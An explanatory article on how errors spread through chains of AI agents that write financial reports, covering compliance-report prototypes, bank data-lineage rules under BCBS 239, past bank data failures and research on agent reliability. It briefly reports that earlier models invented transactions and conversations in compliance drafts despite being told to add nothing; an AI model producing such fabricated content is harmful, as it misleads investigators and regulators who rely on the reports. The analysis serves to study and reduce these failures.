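# Error propagation and data lineage in multi-agent reporting pipelines

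## What is a multi-agent reporting pipeline, and how can it go wrong?

A multi-agent reporting pipeline is a chain or network of AI agents that turns source data into a finished report. One agent may copy figures from documents, another add them up, a third write the text and a fourth check it. Several published prototypes produce compliance reports for financial firms, whose staff otherwise spend hours compiling each one by hand. The same kind of pipeline could produce a board's risk report or a statement to investors. People who act on such documents rarely check the source data, so a mistake in the first step can reach them stated as fact, even though every later step handled its input correctly.

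Each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that its developers have trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Predicting text this way is enough to answer questions, summarise a contract or write software, but it has weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, lists several. The same input can produce different outputs, because the software picks at random among likely continuations. A small change of wording can alter the result. A model that does well at a hard task may fail at an easier, related one, such as reading a value off a chart. Models have improved a good deal since the guide appeared in July 2025, so its list is more reliable on the kinds of failure than on how often they happen.

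An agent is a language model that carries out one part of a task. It has a role, instructions and often tools, such as a calculator or database access. Reid and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for systems that choose their own next step, and call a fixed sequence of model calls a "workflow". Many reporting pipelines would be workflows under that definition. The distinction matters little for how errors spread, since Reid and colleagues note that errors cascade through workflows too.

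A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. The second agent receives the output, such as a table, paragraph, or file, but usually not everything the first agent had available when producing it.

### Two systems that write compliance reports

In the United States, a financial institution that detects signs of money laundering, fraud or terrorist financing must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities, normally within 30 days. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) lists the report's contents as names, accounts, dates, and a written narrative of who did what, when, where and how. The narrative takes the most work. According to the benchmarks that *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) cites for its own prototype, an average case takes about two hours and a complex one up to 21.

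A team at Duke University, with the bank BNY Mellon as partner, built a system of five agents for this and similar filings. Duke University's *ComplAI* (2026) names them as Router, Aggregator, Narrative Generator, Evaluator and PDF Filer, and the titles suggest the order of work:

1. The Router directs a case to the right process, since the system also handles reports of large cash transactions and sanctions filings.
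2. The Aggregator collects the data for the case.
3. The Narrative Generator writes the account. Software first retrieves relevant material and places it in front of the model, together with a few worked examples.
4. The Evaluator tests the draft with fixed rules and with a score from a language model.
5. The PDF Filer produces the finished form.

The system also includes a store that it can search by meaning, a conventional database for exact checks and audit logging, and a fast temporary memory. A person reviews each report, though Duke's description does not place that review at a particular step.

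The team says one report takes about 25 seconds of computing and four minutes of review, compared with two hours by hand, and costs about $3 instead of $75. It also gives a throughput of about 14 reports an hour, a 27-fold improvement. Both figures follow from the times (two hours divided by 4 minutes 25 seconds is 27), and nearly all of the time per report is human reading. If a reviewer needed twenty minutes to check a narrative against its sources, throughput would drop to about three reports an hour and the improvement to roughly sixfold. Duke published no error rate, so nobody can tell from these results whether four minutes is enough.

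Co-Investigator AI has more parts, and Naik and colleagues describe them in more detail. The first layer converts raw transaction and account records into structured summaries, and a privacy filter masks sensitive details. Statistical models then rank the likely types of crime. A planning agent uses the ranking to start specialist agents, such as one for unusual payment volumes and one for high-risk countries. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. A writing agent drafts the narrative, a validation agent checks it, and a human investigator edits the result.

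The team split up the work partly because a single model had done it badly. When they gave whole cases to models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, now long superseded, the drafts for complicated cases contained invented transactions and conversations, even though the team had explicitly told the models to add nothing. Checking the drafts took up the time that the models had saved.

Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the multi-agent version's drafts 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, which the paper converts to 70% and 61%. The lowest possible rating would convert to 20%. The paper's conclusion presents the 61% as time saved, but the figure is a rescaled opinion, and no one appears to have timed the work.

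### How far banks use such chains

There is little evidence that banks use chains of agents to produce reports in live operation, though agents themselves are common. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulators, surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most of this use supports human decisions. Some 46% of firms had agents that act within set rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The most common types were office productivity tools and coding assistants.

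Surveys beyond Britain show a similar pattern. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that AI was concentrated in internal operations, where 79% of respondents were at least piloting process automation. In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon reports that about 21% of firms in a global survey had taken agents past the pilot stage, and suspects that most of these are young technology companies rather than established banks.

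The 79% figure covers process automation with any kind of AI, and the figures for agents count firms that use them for any purpose. None of these figures distinguishes a single coding assistant from five agents working in sequence on a regulatory filing. In its introduction to *Agents of Change* (2026), the trade association techUK cites live systems in fraud detection, capital markets research and insurance pricing, but does not mention regulatory reporting. Naik and colleagues say their validation agent works on live cases, but they do not report how many errors it caught or missed in those cases. For now, the risk to bank reporting has to be judged mostly from prototypes, experiments and banks' past handling of their own data.

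### One misread figure

In a hypothetical example, a bank has three subsidiaries that lend to companies in the same borrower group. Their loans are €412 million, €296 million and €95 million, which total €803 million. The bank limits its lending to any one group to €800 million, because the failure of a very large borrower could seriously damage it. Last quarter the total was €760 million. Four agents prepare the report for the board's risk committee.

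The extracting agent copies the figures from the subsidiaries' quarterly returns into a table, but reads 296 as 269. Everything else in the table is correct, including the names, currency and date, and every row has a number of a plausible size.

The calculating agent correctly adds 412, 269 and 95 to get 776. It then correctly subtracts this from the limit and finds €24 million to spare.

The writing agent receives the total, the limit and last quarter's figure. It writes that lending to the group rose modestly to €776 million and remains within the limit. That judgement is based on a misread digit, but the number 269 may not appear in the text.

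The reviewing agent compares the draft with the table. The numbers in the table add up, the sentence in the draft matches their sum, and a rise of €16 million on the quarter looks ordinary. The true rise of €43 million would look less ordinary, so comparing the figures with last quarter's would make the wrong one seem more plausible. The agent approves the report, and the committee does not learn that the bank is €3 million over its limit.

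Reid and colleagues give a similar example, also invented, about a manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent places rush orders for 105,000 units. They argue that an agent "typically accepts the flawed input uncritically", where a colleague might have stopped to question it, but this describes expected behaviour rather than a measured result. A human would also be more likely to question a tenfold jump in demand than a loan figure that is 9% too low. In the loan example, a human reviewer with only the table and the draft would probably have approved the report as well.

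In the bank's case, the error stays at €27 million from the first step to the last, but its effect grows because the true total is just above the limit. Here, *amplification* means this growth in effect. If the true total had been €700 million, the same error would have produced €673 million, and the verdict on the limit would still have been correct. The printed figure would have been wrong, but the error's effect would have shrunk, or *attenuated*, along the way.

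Naik and colleagues list fault isolation as an advantage of dividing work between agents, meaning that a failure in one does not cascade to the others. This is reasonable for an agent that crashes, since the rest of the system can keep running and engineers know where to look. But the extracting agent kept running and delivered a well-formed table on time, so the pipeline passed the table to the next agent. Their validation agent offers some protection, because it checks amounts and dates in the narrative against the "original parsed data" as well as the specialist agents' findings. However, parsing is itself a processing step, and if it introduces a mistake, a narrative that repeats the mistake will pass the comparison. There is less room for such mistakes with bank transactions, which mostly arrive as structured records and are harder to misread than a scanned return.

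### Kinds of error

A misread number is one of several ways a report can go wrong, and the others would look different in the same example.

| Kind of error | What happens | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong extraction | The agent copies a value that differs from the source | 296 becomes 269 |
| Wrong unit or definition | The digits are right but their meaning is not | The third subsidiary's 95 is in dollars, and the agent adds it as euros |
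| Wrong calculation | Correct inputs go through a faulty operation | The agent counts one subsidiary twice |
| Omission | Something relevant drops out | The third subsidiary is missing, and the total is 708 |
| Unsupported inference | The text asserts what no source shows | The report attributes the rise to "seasonal borrowing" |
| Stale source | The agent uses a genuine but outdated document | One figure comes from last quarter's return |

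Writers on AI often use *hallucination* to mean a statement by a model that its sources do not support. The term fits the seasonal borrowing and, strictly, the 269 too, so the narrower names are more useful for deciding what to check. Comparing each number with the source document catches the 269 but misses the dollar figure, because its digits match. It also misses last quarter's return if the checker opens the same old file. An omission is even harder to spot from the finished report, because there is no wrong number to look up.

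### What a record of origins would show

Data lineage is the record of where a figure or claim came from and every step that changed it. Researchers often call it *provenance*. Banks had trouble tracing their own figures long before language models, and the Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data and risk reporting (BCBS 239) were partly a response to that problem.

For the loan report, lineage would let a reader trace the words "within the limit" back to the comparison of 776 with 800, then to the three numbers behind 776, and then to the line in the second subsidiary's return from which the extracting agent took 269. That line contains 296. Lineage alone would not flag the error, because it would link 269 to its source just as it would a correct figure. A person or an automatic check has to compare the figure with the return. Lineage makes that comparison quick if it is detailed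 enough. A reader can follow a link to one cell in seconds, but has to search if the link is to a forty-page file. An audit log like ComplAI's could be detailed or coarse, depending on whether it ties each statement to a particular record or only lists which agent ran and when.

Such a record also helps staff distinguish an error's origin, spread and detection, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a finance officer at the second subsidiary reads the report some weeks later and sees that the group total cannot be right. Staff first suspect the calculation, but when they rerun the calculating agent they get 776 again, because the fault originated one step earlier. Once they find it, they still have to trace how far it spread by following the lineage forwards from 269 to every other total, chart and report that drew on the same table. Correcting only the sentence in the board's report would leave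 the 269 in place, and next quarter's report would measure the change in lending from 776.

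## Why have banks struggled to trace their own figures?

A large bank consists of many separate companies in different countries, often with different computer systems. To find out how much the whole group would lose if one borrower failed, head office staff must collect a figure from each company and add them up, much as the agents did in the loan example. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not do this quickly or accurately, and some failed to manage their risks properly as a result. In response, the Basel Committee, a forum in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), which bankers call BCBS 239.

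The document contains 14 principles, 11 for banks and three for the supervisors who check on them. The largest international banks, whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide, had until January 2016 to comply. All the Committee's members support the principles, but the Committee cannot make law, and some countries never wrote them into their own rules.

### What a bank should be able to do

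Several requirements in the 2013 text are impossible to meet without data lineage, although the word "lineage" does not appear in it. A bank should compare its risk data with the sources, including its accounts where appropriate, and explain any differences. It should document every automated or manual process it uses to combine data. It should also keep a "dictionary" of its terms, so that a word like "exposure" (the amount a bank stands to lose) means the same thing in every department.

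Principle 2 deals with data architecture, the way a bank organises and connects its stores of data. Among other things, it calls for a single identifier for each customer across the group. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) lists inconsistent customer codes among the failures supervisors had seen. In the loan example, the third subsidiary might hold the borrower under a different code from the other two, so a search for the usual code would miss that subsidiary's loan.

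Principle 3 covers the accuracy of the data, and Principle 7 covers the accuracy of the finished reports. Banks may use spreadsheets and manual steps with proper controls, but the Committee prefers automation because it expects fewer errors. Supervisors found banks whose staff changed figures by hand without a policy or documentation, and banks that never compared the risk department's numbers with the finance department's. Some had "non-blocking" checks, which raise a warning about bad data but let it through.

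Under Principle 4 (completeness), a bank should capture all its material risks. It may leave something out only if the omission would not change a decision. By that test, the €27 million error in the loan example is material, because it hides a breach of the limit. Some reports are incomplete because local law prevents the bank from collecting data from its foreign subsidiaries.

Timeliness (Principle 5) means producing up-to-date figures fast enough for the risk in question, and faster in a crisis. The Basel Committee puts total exposure to a large corporate borrower first in its list of critical risks. At some banks, combining the data and approving the report took so long that the figures were out of date by the time it came out.

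Adaptability (Principle 6) means being able to answer questions nobody planned for, such as how much the bank had lent in particular countries as of last Friday. A bank cannot do this if its subsidiaries send head office only totals, because staff there cannot break a total down by country. One bank recognised this problem only when it needed its exposures to individual trading partners during a period of market stress.

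A bank should meet all these principles at once and compromise only in exceptional cases. This is hardest in a crisis. During the pandemic, supervisors asked for more detailed figures more often, and some banks could supply them only by going back to laborious manual work, which made mistakes more likely.

### Ten years of progress reports

The most recent full assessment, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), covers 31 of the world's largest banks, using data from June 2022. Two of them complied fully with all eleven principles, more than six years after the deadline. No principle had full compliance at every bank.

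Each bank's supervisor filled in a common questionnaire and rated the bank from 1 to 4 on each principle. A 4 means full compliance, a 3 means only minor work remains, a 2 means the bank needs to take significant action, and a 1 means it has not adopted the principle. Supervisors drew on inspections, internal reports and the banks' own assessments. Some also ran "fire drills", in which a bank has to produce particular figures at short notice.

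In a survey before the deadline, 14 of 31 banks expected to miss it, up from 10 in 2013, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. After the deadline, the Committee found one fully compliant bank, as quoted in A-Team Insight's *BCBS says bank compliance with risk aggregation principles is unsatisfactory*. The count rose to three in the 2017 assessment, fell to zero in 2019 and reached two in 2022.

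These changes reflect how the banks were assessed as much as how well they complied. The Basel Committee attributed the fall from three to zero partly to deeper analysis and to banks widening the scope of their projects. In 2023 it again warned that closer supervision in some countries might explain some of the changes. The banks' own forecasts were also unreliable. In the 2019 assessment, 23 of 34 banks expected to comply by the end of 2020.

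Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, published how many of 33 banks were at each level in 2019. The table shows the principles most relevant to tracing a figure and, for comparison, the principle on distribution, which requires a bank to get its reports to the right people while keeping them confidential. The last column gives the change in the average rating by 2022, when the sample was slightly different.

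| Principle | Materially non-compliant (2) | Largely compliant (3) | Fully compliant (4) | Average by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Data architecture | 9 | 19 | 5 | Higher |
| 3. Accuracy of data | 7 | 22 | 4 | Higher |
| 4. Completeness | 4 | 20 | 9 | About the same |
| 5. Timeliness | 5 | 22 | 6 | Lower |
| 6. Adaptability | 7 | 17 | 9 | About the same |
| 7. Accuracy of reports | 6 | 20 | 7 | Lower |
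| 11. Distribution | 1 | 14 | 18 | Higher |

Banks were much better at delivering reports than at getting the data in them right. Eighteen of the 33 banks complied fully on distribution, but only four did on data accuracy. Earlier, the number of banks materially non-compliant on data architecture had fallen from 14 in 2017 to nine in 2019, but progress then almost stopped. PwC's *BCBS 239 Progress Report* (2024) puts the average rating across all principles at 3.14 in 2019 and 3.17 in 2022.

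Banks tended to rate themselves more highly than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while still running multi-year projects to fix serious data problems. According to the Basel Committee, most of these banks read the principles narrowly and treated their wider data problems as a separate matter.

The Basel Committee has not published new ratings since. Its short January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, is based on meetings with supervisors and banks and contains no new guidance. The newsletter says banks still find parts of BCBS 239 difficult, including data lineage and producing unplanned reports in a crisis.

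### Pressure from the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has been more forceful. In its May 2024 guide on risk data, it spells out what the 2013 principles left implicit. It asks banks for complete and up-to-date lineage for the main risk figures, at the level of individual data attributes, such as the amount or currency of a loan. The lineage should start where the bank first captures the data and include each later extraction and transformation. For the loan report, this would mean a link to the cell containing 296.

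EY consultants quoted in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) wrote that banks had interpreted the principles differently and that many had taken shortcuts where they could. The consultants saw the ECB's guide as its response.

Inspections and reviews of banks between 2022 and 2024 found weaknesses in board involvement, IT systems and data accuracy. In December 2024 the ECB adopted a strategy for monitoring every bank under its supervision, with a defined process for escalating cases. The ECB began with board responsibility and planned to move on to data quality and IT. Its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* calls banks' progress slow and reports that the average score for risk data did not improve in the 2025 annual review.

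The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) followed on 19 November 2026. When it announced its decisions that day, the ECB (2026) emphasised banks' financial and operational resilience. The previous year's plan had placed risk data under operational resilience.

### A formula at JPMorgan

In January 2013, the same month the Basel Committee published its principles, JPMorgan Chase released an internal task force's report on a trading loss of more than $6 billion. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

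Value-at-risk was one measure that should have signalled the danger. It estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012 the office's trading pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. Late that month the office switched to a new model, which brought the figure back below the limit.

The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum.

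Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. Dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives the correct answer of 9.5%. Dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change it processed. The model used these changes to estimate volatility, meaning how much rates move. The task force concluded that the mistake probably halved the volatility estimate and lowered the value-at-risk.

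In April 2012 the bank reported that the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The difference reflects every change between the two models, so it does not show how much the one formula contributed.

The trades would have lost money even with a correct spreadsheet, but because of the new model, the bank missed a warning while the position was still growing. The sudden drop in the figure could have raised suspicion, but the office had expected the new model to produce a lower number. The bank's model reviewers had noticed the manual copying before they approved the model. The office had promised to automate the process but never finished, and the reviewers did not follow up.

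A record that listed only the published figure's sources would not have exposed this mistake, because those sources, the market rates, were correct. The record would also have needed to include the formula, and someone would have had to read it.

### Citigroup's orders

In October 2020, two American regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, issued consent orders requiring Citigroup to repair its risk management, data governance and internal controls. A consent order is a binding instruction that a bank agrees to follow. The OCC also fined Citigroup's main banking subsidiary $400 million for what it described as longstanding failures.

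In July 2024 both regulators fined the group again because its repairs were too slow. The OCC's penalty was $75 million and the Federal Reserve's about $61 million. The Federal Reserve criticised slow progress on data quality and a lack of "compensating controls", meaning extra checks that limit the harm from a known weakness until the bank can fix it. The OCC amended its 2020 order to require the bank to show that it was putting enough resources into the work. It withdrew the amendment in December 2025 but left the original order in force, more than five years after issuing it.

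At JPMorgan, investigators could identify one faulty formula and work out what it did, whereas Citigroup's regulators objected to its processes for managing data and did not publish a list of wrong figures. A bank with such problems may still produce mostly correct reports, but neither its board nor its supervisors can be confident that it does.

### Why the problem has lasted

Much of the difficulty comes from old computer systems. Banks have grown through mergers, and each merger adds systems that store data in their own ways. Replacing these systems is slow because the projects depend on each other. For example, a new central database is of limited use until the systems that feed it have changed too. Adding technology can also make the problem worse. One bank in the 2023 report had set up many "data lakes", large stores that hold data in its original form, across its companies and departments.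 Each was managed separately, and some of the data was duplicated or never used.

Where a bank's systems do not connect, staff move data between them by hand. An analyst might download a table, correct an obvious mistake, convert a currency and paste the result into another file. Even if these changes are sensible, anyone who later traces the figure will get no further than the analyst's spreadsheet. One bank in the 2023 report managed this better by making corrections through a dedicated application, following a documented process, and informing the committees that oversaw the data about manual adjustments.

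Inconsistent definitions are another obstacle. One unit may count a loan from the day the bank signs the contract, and another from the day it pays out the money. Each figure is correct by its own definition, but their sum does not measure anything useful. A shared data dictionary is supposed to prevent this. Deloitte reported from the 2019 assessment that over 70% of banks' data dictionaries still fell short of BCBS 239, although most had improved significantly.

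Even a good record of lineage goes out of date. Suppose a team spends months mapping how a figure passes through twelve systems, and then a programmer changes a filter in one of them. The map is now wrong, and the error may go unnoticed until someone needs the map. The Basel Committee calls this the "dynamic nature" of lineage, and reports that banks find lineage expensive to maintain and have trouble finding suitable software to buy.

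In 2013 the Committee warned that banks might give the work less priority as memories of the crisis faded, because the costs come early and the benefits may take years. Ten years later it found that many programmes had too little money and attention from boards. Supervisors had not pushed very hard either, mostly sending letters or demanding independent reviews. They very rarely used measures that cost a bank money, such as higher capital requirements or limits on dividends. Even Citigroup's $400 million fine came to less than 4% of its profit for 2020.

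These explanations come from supervisors and banks, and no one has measured how much each contributes. Banks may also have made more progress than their ratings show. Supervisors have learned to look more closely, and many banks have extended their programmes to financial and regulatory reports, so a bank with the same rating as in 2019 may still have improved. But these changes would not explain why basic weaknesses, such as incomplete lineage, keep appearing in report after report.

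### How far the comparison with agents holds

The ratings are supervisors' judgements of what a bank is able to do. A bank rated 2 may still send its board correct figures because its staff spend weeks checking them by hand, and a bank rated 4 could have a faulty formula that nobody has noticed. The Committee's reports contain no count of wrong figures and no test of whether banks with better ratings make fewer mistakes, so the ratings cannot be used to estimate how often a pipeline of agents would print a wrong figure.

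Agents' mistakes are also harder to reproduce than those of ordinary software. JPMorgan's formula halved every change, every time. Once staff find an error like this, they can reproduce it, correct it and recalculate every figure it affected. But an agent that reads 296 as 269 on Monday may read the same page correctly on Tuesday, so a correct second answer does not show that the first was correct. To find out what happened, staff need a copy of what the agent produced on Monday.

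The contrast is weaker for banks' manual work. An analyst who copies numbers between spreadsheets also makes irregular mistakes, and may not remember later why a figure changed. Banks' experience with manual adjustments is probably a better guide to agents than their experience with old software. The Committee's preference for automation depends on automated steps being more reliable than manual ones, but a pipeline of agents is automated and can still make the kinds of mistakes that automation was supposed to remove. A bank that replaced its analysts with agents might appear to have moved towards Principle 3 without making its figures any more accurate.

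Lineage is easier to record in a new agent pipeline, because its builders can have software save every input and output from the first day. Banks have had to reconstruct the lineage of systems that were already in use, some of them decades old. But the pipeline's record starts only where the pipeline does. If the three subsidiaries define the borrower group differently, the agents will add up figures that are not comparable, even if the log records every step. The Basel Committee says of digital projects in general that banks should get their source data right first, because its quality determines the later results. Banks hope that AI will help them map their data flows and maintain lineage, but many lacked good enough data to start with. In January 2026 the Committee described this use of AI as still at an early stage.

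Outdated records may well be a worse problem with agents. If a supplier updates the language model or an employee rewrites an agent's instructions, a description of the pipeline written in March no longer fits the one running in June. Some agents also choose their own next step, so two reports produced on the same day may have gone through different steps. A bank can map a fixed system and update the map when the system changes, but for agents like these it would need a separate record of each run.

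Some of the banks' failures can also happen in a chain of agents. A writing agent that receives only the figure 776 cannot see that one of the three loans behind it is wrong, just as a head office that receives only totals cannot regroup them. A non-blocking check between two agents has the same weakness as one between two databases, because the next step can go ahead despite the warning.

The incentives are similar too. The Duke team could quantify the time its system saves. The value of good lineage is much harder to show in advance, because it depends on how often someone will later question a figure and how much harm a wrong one would do. A manager with a limited budget can easily justify faster reports and put off record-keeping, as many banks did after 2013.

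## How fast do errors build up along a chain?

The simplest way to estimate a chain's reliability is to multiply the reliabilities of its steps. If each of n steps goes right with probability p, all of them go right with probability pⁿ. Engineers call this the product rule, or Lusser's law. With p = 0.98, five steps all go right 90% of the time, ten steps 82% and fifty steps 36%.

The same rule applies to the number of figures in a report. If a report contains 200 figures and each is right with probability 99.5%, all 200 are right only about 37% of the time. Such a report has one wrong figure on average. For a report to have a 95% chance of no wrong figures, each figure would need to be 99.97% reliable, or wrong about once in 3,900.

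Small improvements to each step therefore make much longer chains possible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a chain's chance of success falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance that each step succeeds. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. The chance of a perfect run drops to one half after about 34 steps if p is 98%, 69 steps if it is 99%, and 693 steps if it is 99.9%.

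People who write about agent systems often use the rule as a warning. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly calculates that ten agents in a row, each 98% accurate, produce a correct result 82% of the time, and that a check catching 90% of mistakes at each handoff would raise this to 98%. The accuracy and catch rates are illustrative, and the second calculation also assumes that every caught mistake gets corrected.

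The product rule assumes that mistakes are independent, that later steps never correct earlier mistakes, and that a single mistake ruins the result. None of these assumptions fully holds for reports. The rule also describes a single line of agents, whereas in a network one mistake can reach several agents at once.

Errors in a report often come in clusters. Suppose the 200 figures come from 20 pages of ten figures each, and an agent that misreads a page gets all ten wrong. If it misreads 0.5% of pages, each figure is still 99.5% reliable and the average report still has one wrong figure. But about 90% of reports have no errors, compared with 37% when errors are independent. The other 10% have at least ten wrong figures each.

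### When later steps repair mistakes

Suppose each step spoils a correct item with probability q and repairs a wrong one with probability c. If a share w of the items is wrong before a step, the wrong share afterwards is

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)q

The first term counts the wrong items that stay wrong, and the second counts the correct items that the step makes wrong. The table shows the result for q = 0.02 and c = 0.1 when every item starts out correct.

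| Steps | Wrong share without repair | Wrong share with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 17% |

Without repair, the share of wrong items keeps climbing towards 100%, but with repair it levels off at q/(q + c), here about 17%. Out of 1,000 items, about 833 are then right and 167 are wrong. Each step spoils 2% of the right items (q) and repairs 10% of the wrong ones (c). Both come to about 17 items, so the share of wrong items stays the same.

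The error rate moves towards 17% wherever it starts, so a batch that is 40% wrong improves and a batch that is 5% wrong gets worse. More rounds of editing can therefore make an accurate draft less accurate.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), using eight language models, all now superseded, and eight sets of questions. They asked each language model the same question again for five rounds, giving it only its previous answer. The spoil and repair rates in a single round closely predicted the accuracy in later rounds. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

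These conditions favored repair because the models had the full question every time and could work out the answer from scratch. In the loan example, only the extracting agent sees the second subsidiary's return, so c is zero for the misread 269 at every later step.

Evidence from longer tasks also suggests that repair depends on what an agent can see. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs by AI agents. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. They did so in 72% of runs for software engineering and 19% for other work at a computer terminal, even though the software agents noticed their own mistakes less often. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing software test gives the agent an error message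 whether or not it suspected a mistake. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, so feedback may not be the whole explanation, but a report has few checks that flag errors as a failing test does.

Agents can also ignore information that would let them repair a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample excludes runs in which an agent corrected the error in time, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate c.

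### How large the error becomes

The product rule counts a wrong figure as a failure whether it is off by one euro or a billion. Readers care about the size of the error in the figures they act on, which depends on the calculations along the chain. In the loan example, a single misreading affects four quantities very differently.

| Quantity (€ million) | True value | Reported value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
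| Second subsidiary's loan | 296 | 269 | 9% too low |
| Total lending to the group | 803 | 776 | 3.4% too low |
| Rise since last quarter | 43 | 16 | 63% too low |
| Room under the limit | −3 | 24 | Opposite conclusion |

Adding the three loans together reduces the percentage error because only one was misread. That loan makes up 37% of the total, so a 9% error in it becomes an error of about 3.4% in the total.

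Subtraction has the opposite effect. When last quarter's €760 million is subtracted from the total, the error is still €27 million, but the true rise is only €43 million. The percentage error therefore grows by a factor of 803/43, or about 19. This factor is larger when the two totals are closer. If lending had really risen by €10 million, the same misreading would have turned the rise into a fall of €17 million. If lending then stayed at €803 million next quarter, comparing it with this quarter's misread total of €776 million would show a false rise of €27 million.

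When a total is near a limit, a very small error can change whether it appears to exceed that limit. Understating the group's true total by €3 million, less than 0.4%, would hide the breach.

Adding many figures together usually reduces the percentage error, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If a bank adds 100 loans of equal size and each figure is typically 9% off in a random direction, the total will typically be only about 0.9% off. This works only if the errors are independent. If an agent uses the wrong exchange rate and makes every loan 9% too low, the total will also be 9% too low.

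A pipeline could therefore extract figures very accurately and still mislead its readers, because boards mostly act on changes, limits and ratios. But many reports that count as failures under the product rule would contain an error too small to affect any decision.

### Failure rates on longer tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates how long 170 tasks in software and related fields would take a person and measures how often AI agents complete them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks that take about 15 minutes.

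Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for such results. An agent has the same chance of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the task, and that agents are not good at recovering from mistakes.

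If the failure rate is constant, tasks that agents complete 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those they complete half the time. METR found that they were between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ord considered the difference between the predicted and measured lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the noise, and offered the constant-rate model as a rough starting point.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a curve that lets the rate change during a task, and the rate appeared to fall for every AI model. Agents would then do better than under a constant rate on tasks longer than the one they complete half the time, and worse on shorter ones. The shorter tasks matter more for reporting, because a bank needs steps that nearly always succeed.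 But two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because they combine easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one, and that half of all tasks are easy. It completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks. If that rate applied to every hour of every task, it would complete 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes about 30%, nearly all of them easy. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that agents become more reliable during a task, even though the hourly risk within each task never changes. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

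The curves may also become less informative for newer models. METR (2026) reported in January that even its updated collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed tasks by giving models the same simple step over and over. Each model received a dictionary that mapped English words to numbers. In every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right almost every time.

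Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it didn't write out any reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the error rate was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Larger models did better with a long, correct history, but they were still more likely to make mistakes when the history contained errors.

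"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not have this weakness. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test of adding up many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

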